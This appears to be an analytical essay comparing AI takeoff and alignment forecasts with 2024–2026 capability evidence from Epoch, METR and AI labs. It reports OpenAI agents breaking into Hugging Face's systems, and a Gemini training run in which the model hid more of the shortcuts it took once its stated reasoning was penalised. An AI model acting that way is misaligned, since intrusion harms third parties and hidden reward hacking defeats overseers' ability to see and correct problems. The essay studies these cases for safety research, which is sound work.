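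No one has tested the combination that Soares predicts. Researchers would need to train a model to behave well, raise its abilities sharply without further safety training, and measure how much of the good behaviour survived. They could compare it with a model whose abilities rose by the same amount in small steps, with corrections along the way. If only the sudden version failed, speed itself would be part of the danger. If both failed in the same way, slower progress would help only by giving developers more time to respond. Researchers could run this experiment on existing models over modest ranges of ability, but extending the result to systems far more capable than people would still be a forecast.

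## Whether AI development has followed the predicted pattern

Both arguments lead to forecasts about AI development, which people on each side made several years ago. AI ability has risen very fast since then, but without a single leap of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares expected. Forecasts about trained goals are harder to judge, because Soares predicted that AI systems would seem well behaved until the leap.

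### What each side said in advance

The table below adds one new name, Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for Open Philanthropy.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018, 2021 | AI becomes useful early, and its contribution to research grows until it matches the human one |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | World output grows by about 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe |
| Soares | 2022 | One system masters many sciences, and its alignment fails at the same time |
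| Pope | 2023 | No leap like the human one, but faster progress once AI does much of the research |
| Davidson | 2023 | About three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them |
| Byrnes | 2025 | A later transition to open-ended learning, probably over a couple of years |

Davidson also expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them within another 1 to 12 months. Astral Codex Ten compares this forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

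Davidson tried to defend the comparison with chimpanzees against Christiano's reply. He imagined that natural selection had been selecting animals for speed, and had produced cheetahs and falcons before accidentally producing humans, who run slowly but went on to build cars and rockets. The jump would then be in speed, the trait under selection. Davidson judged this evidence two or three times as likely if some new technique could improve AI enormously within months than if none could, which would raise a 10% belief in such a technique to between 18% and 25%. He kept the update small partly because nobody has observed this imaginary version of evolution.

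Soares wrote in advance that if a language model learned to answer moral questions as well as any other kind, this would be "not much evidence either way" about his forecast. He wanted to be able to point back to this remark when people later cited such results. He also thought that most of the evidence that could give early warning was already available in 2022. By his own account, several years of well-behaved models therefore do little to test his forecast. They can't support it either, since his critics also expected well-behaved models.

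One disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky did produce a clear result. In early 2022 Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI would improve at mathematics by a factor of at least two. It doesn't show that the improvement was a sudden jump, since steady progress can also be faster than forecast.

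### How often other technologies have jumped

Christiano bases his expectation of smooth progress on the history of technology, which AI Impacts has searched for exceptions. In 2020 Katja Grace reported on 37 technological trends. Her team measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and found ten events each equal to more than a century of progress. Some, such as the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, came from a new principle. Others came from building on an unusual scale, as with the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any before it.

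Large jumps therefore do happen, but they are uncommon. The team chose many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump, so large jumps are probably rarer across all technologies. The survey's unit of measurement is also useful for AI, because a jump of a few points on a benchmark means little unless we know how long those points would otherwise have taken.

### The steps between leading models

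The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index of general capability. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the best released models have gained about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The table lists some of the models that took the lead. Its last column converts each gain into months of progress, using the older rate for the two models from 2024 and the newer rate for the rest.

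| New leader | Released | Index | Gain over previous leader | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 13 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 12 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

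The nearest thing to a jump is in the first two rows. In the six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models improved as much as they would have in two years at the old rate, because developers used much more reinforcement learning and had models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that two straight lines fitted the record best, one for the older models and another for the reasoning models, with a step up between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the second. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well.

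In 2024 somebody found a better method, as Yudkowsky had worried would happen. It brought a modest jump and faster progress, and rivals copied it within months. This is some evidence for Christiano's view of how discoveries work in a large industry, but it is only one discovery, and a jump of two years' progress is tiny compared with the century-sized jumps in AI Impacts' survey.

The gaps between competitors have also narrowed. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. When people told Soares that other teams would have systems nearly as good as the leader's, he answered that humans had left every other animal behind. Released models have fit the prediction of close competitors better than they have fit his comparison.

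AI models can abruptly become more useful even while their scores on a capability index rise smoothly, and this seems to have happened in programming. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 an inflection point because small improvements had taken the models across a threshold where much harder programming problems became possible. On Epoch's index, however, Opus 4.5 was level with GPT-5, which was three months older, and GPT-5.2 was only a quarter of a point above Gemini 3 Pro.

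The index covers only released models, and the uncertainty in a typical score is about as large as most of the steps in the table. A gain from 150 to 160 also may not represent the same increase in ability as a gain from 130 to 140.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, roughly a 3.3-fold increase each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or an eightfold increase each year.

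The tasks then became too easy to measure the best models well. In May 2026 METR warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As of January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

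Equal gains in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A small gain in ability can therefore take a model from three-minute tasks to half-hour ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder. Someone who looked only at the horizon could mistake the rise from three minutes to 30 for a large gain in ability.

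So the public record of capability contains one visible change of pace and no jump across the human range. That counts against forecasts of a jump during these years, but not by much. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave even odds to a jump at some time in the next ten years, with each year equally likely. After four years without one, the probability falls to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

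If a forecaster expects the jump only at a level of ability that no AI has reached, AI development so far gives them no reason to change their forecast. Soares's forecast is close to this, since he expects the jump when a system can master whole sciences well enough to threaten the world.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Pope said his argument does not rule out a fast takeoff caused by AI systems helping to build better AI systems. The best outside evidence about this feedback loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff in return for the right to redact what METR published.

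Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors). Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It thinks Anthropic's use of AI probably accounts for most of the present speed-up, but that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

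These findings depend partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress had barely changed apart from a single step. People who rely on public information would therefore notice an acceleration late, which counts against the expectation that a gradual takeoff would give the public plenty of warning.

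Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the size of the speed-up was hard to determine, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

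Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Why would progress only double? One possible reason is that AI helps with only part of the work. If it makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of

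1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With p at one half and s at 12, the result is 1.85. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that researchers who can write code much faster test more ideas, but good ideas may remain about as rare as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

By the same formula, if AI came to help with 90% of the work, a 12-fold speedup on that part would make the whole 5.7 times faster. If AI helped with all of the work, the whole would be 12 times faster. Progress would accelerate most as AI began to help with the last tasks that humans still did alone, even if AI improved no faster than before.

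At OpenAI, people still do many of those tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind the company's newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It also reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly above Epoch's 14.

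Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's agents fail more than half the time on tasks of a few hours, while METR's benchmark has trouble measuring the best models because they can complete such long tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real projects often lack. Naam's point weakens forecasts that just extend METR's trend line, but success rates that roughly double in seven months are still rapid progress.

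In 2021, Christiano described a scenario in which the pace of research doubles, doubles again six months later, and doubles a third time three months after that. If Anthropic reached the first doubling in October 2026, this schedule would put a fourfold speed-up in April 2027 and an eightfold one in July. Christiano's schedule was an illustration, and METR's estimate covers one company and includes causes other than AI. But the schedule shows how quickly a continuous takeoff could go from here.

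In Davidson's model, the feedback loop stays weak if some tasks hold up all the others, or if extra researchers mostly get in each other's way. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

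The acceleration of AI research differs from the human case. On Pope's account, human ancestors advanced quickly because they began to retain what each generation had learned, whereas AI companies are speeding up a research process that already retained its results. Christiano, Pope and Davidson all predicted some acceleration of this kind, and in 2008 Yudkowsky had described AI improving itself. The acceleration makes a fast takeoff in calendar time more likely, but it is little evidence for one reading of human evolution over another.

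### Mathematics as a test of accumulation

In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that AI had not yet autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. That claim was soon out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

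In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead near the end, so the proof was a collaboration. OpenAI has also reported new results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

These results refute less of Byrnes's argument than they might seem to, because he had already accepted that a proof checker lets AI improve at mathematics without new human data. He was asking whether AI has the judgement to make progress in fields that have no such checker.

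A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps complete the proof, so finding a long proof requires judgement that the checker doesn't supply. If a proof takes 100 steps and each offers ten valid moves, there are 10^100 routes, far too many to try. A system that finds long proofs must have learned to recognise promising moves.

Systems may have learned this sense of promise from fields in which their answers could eventually be checked. So far, the evidence suggests that it carries over only partly to fields where they can't be. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before the reasoning models.

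*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit Byrnes's distinction well. However, a test that every model fails can't show how close any of them is to passing. Arithmetic scores had a similar problem, because they rose steeply when only fully correct answers counted but more smoothly when models got partial credit.

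### What memory adds

Byrnes also said that released models could not retain what they figured out after a conversation ended. Developers have since worked on this. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 did better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed old material to make room for new. Agents can also store notes in files and read them later, though this doesn't change their parameters.

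Storing ideas is easier than choosing which ones to store. Suppose 60% of a system's new ideas are right, and each new piece of work relies on five stored ideas. Suppose imperfect judgement keeps 90% of the right ideas and 30% of the wrong ones, while a proof checker keeps only the right ones.

| How the system chooses what to keep | Stored ideas that are right | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
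| It keeps everything | 60% | 8% |
| It uses imperfect judgement | 82% | 37% |
| It uses a proof checker | 100% | 100% |

An AI system with memory can build on its earlier results indefinitely if something checks them. Otherwise, errors also accumulate, and the system's judgement matters more as its memory gets longer.

So Byrnes's 2025 description is out of date for mathematics and partly out of date for memory. His prediction of a later transition in every other field remains untested. If AI judgement in those fields improves slowly from one model to the next, the transition will look like the rest of Epoch's index. If judgement stays poor until a new method improves it, AI could gain open-ended learning in many fields at about the same time.

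### Whether models have kept their trained goals

In March 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* described researchers who had become more hopeful about alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. In 2019, well-known AI researchers were still debating whether a machine could learn to understand human values. Models trained on human writing now understand those values "fairly innately", in Garriga-Alonso's words. Early humans had no comparable understanding of genetic fitness.

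But a model that understands a value doesn't necessarily act on it. Soares had discounted models' good moral answers for this reason, and a system that pursues approval has to understand its developers' values at least as well as one that shares them. This evidence rules out one cause of the mismatch seen in humans, but AI systems could still have a similar mismatch.

The second reason for hope is that developers can correct mistakes as they go. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that safeguards can develop step by step along with the models. Garriga-Alonso thinks that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. His optimism about alignment therefore depends on progress staying smooth, since a sudden jump would deprive developers of the chance to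 learn from smaller failures.

A recent example of such learning followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's research effort on safety and alignment then grew noticeably faster. The company reports a 77% rise in documented working weeks from January to September, though part of that rise came before the incident. Natural selection has no comparable way of studying a failure and changing the process that produced it. But OpenAI, a leading company, had trained and tested the agents, and its tests did not prevent the intrusion.

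Correction can also teach a model to hide a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which on its own would have suggested that the correction was working, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

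Google found the problem, which supports the hopeful view, and it cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. But the episode also illustrates Yudkowsky's mechanism in a real training run, because training rewarded whatever appeared good when it was scored. Developers can correct a model step by step only if they can see what is wrong, and careless correction can make problems harder to see.

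Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models are not yet truly superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization with colleagues and now works at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Singh (2026), in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

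Other informed people have drawn a very different conclusion from much the same record. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. A change that large requires evidence about 12 times as likely if extinction is not coming as if it is. On Soares's view, good behaviour by today's models is almost equally likely either way, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate. Most of this disagreement is about whether the behaviour of supervised, roughly human-level systems shows how more capable ones will behave.

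### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Both sides' forecasts are consistent with good answers to moral questions, rising benchmark scores and AI that speeds up research. The small steps between leading models are evidence for continuous progress. Failures like the one at Google show that the obstacles to correction are real, but developers may still be able to overcome them.

Tests of judgement outside mathematics and programming would better distinguish Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's. If METR's staff found 5% of one model's proposed evaluations useful, then 15% of the next model's and 30% of the one after that, the results would fit the pattern Christiano expects. A rise from almost none to most within one generation, along with similar rises in law, strategy and experimental science, would look much more like the human transition as Yudkowsky describes it. METR would need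 to score partial successes to tell a real jump from one created by a strict pass mark.

To assess the alignment argument, developers could run a fixed set of hidden tests on every new model, including unreleased ones, and plot safeguard failures against capability. If failures rose no faster after unusually large gains in capability than after small ones, Soares's forecast would lose support, at least over the range tested. If safeguards that had worked for several generations failed together after one large gain, and retraining only made the failures harder to see, his forecast would gain strong support. The largest gain so far, in late 2024, is only a weak test because the resulting models were still well within people's ability to supervise.
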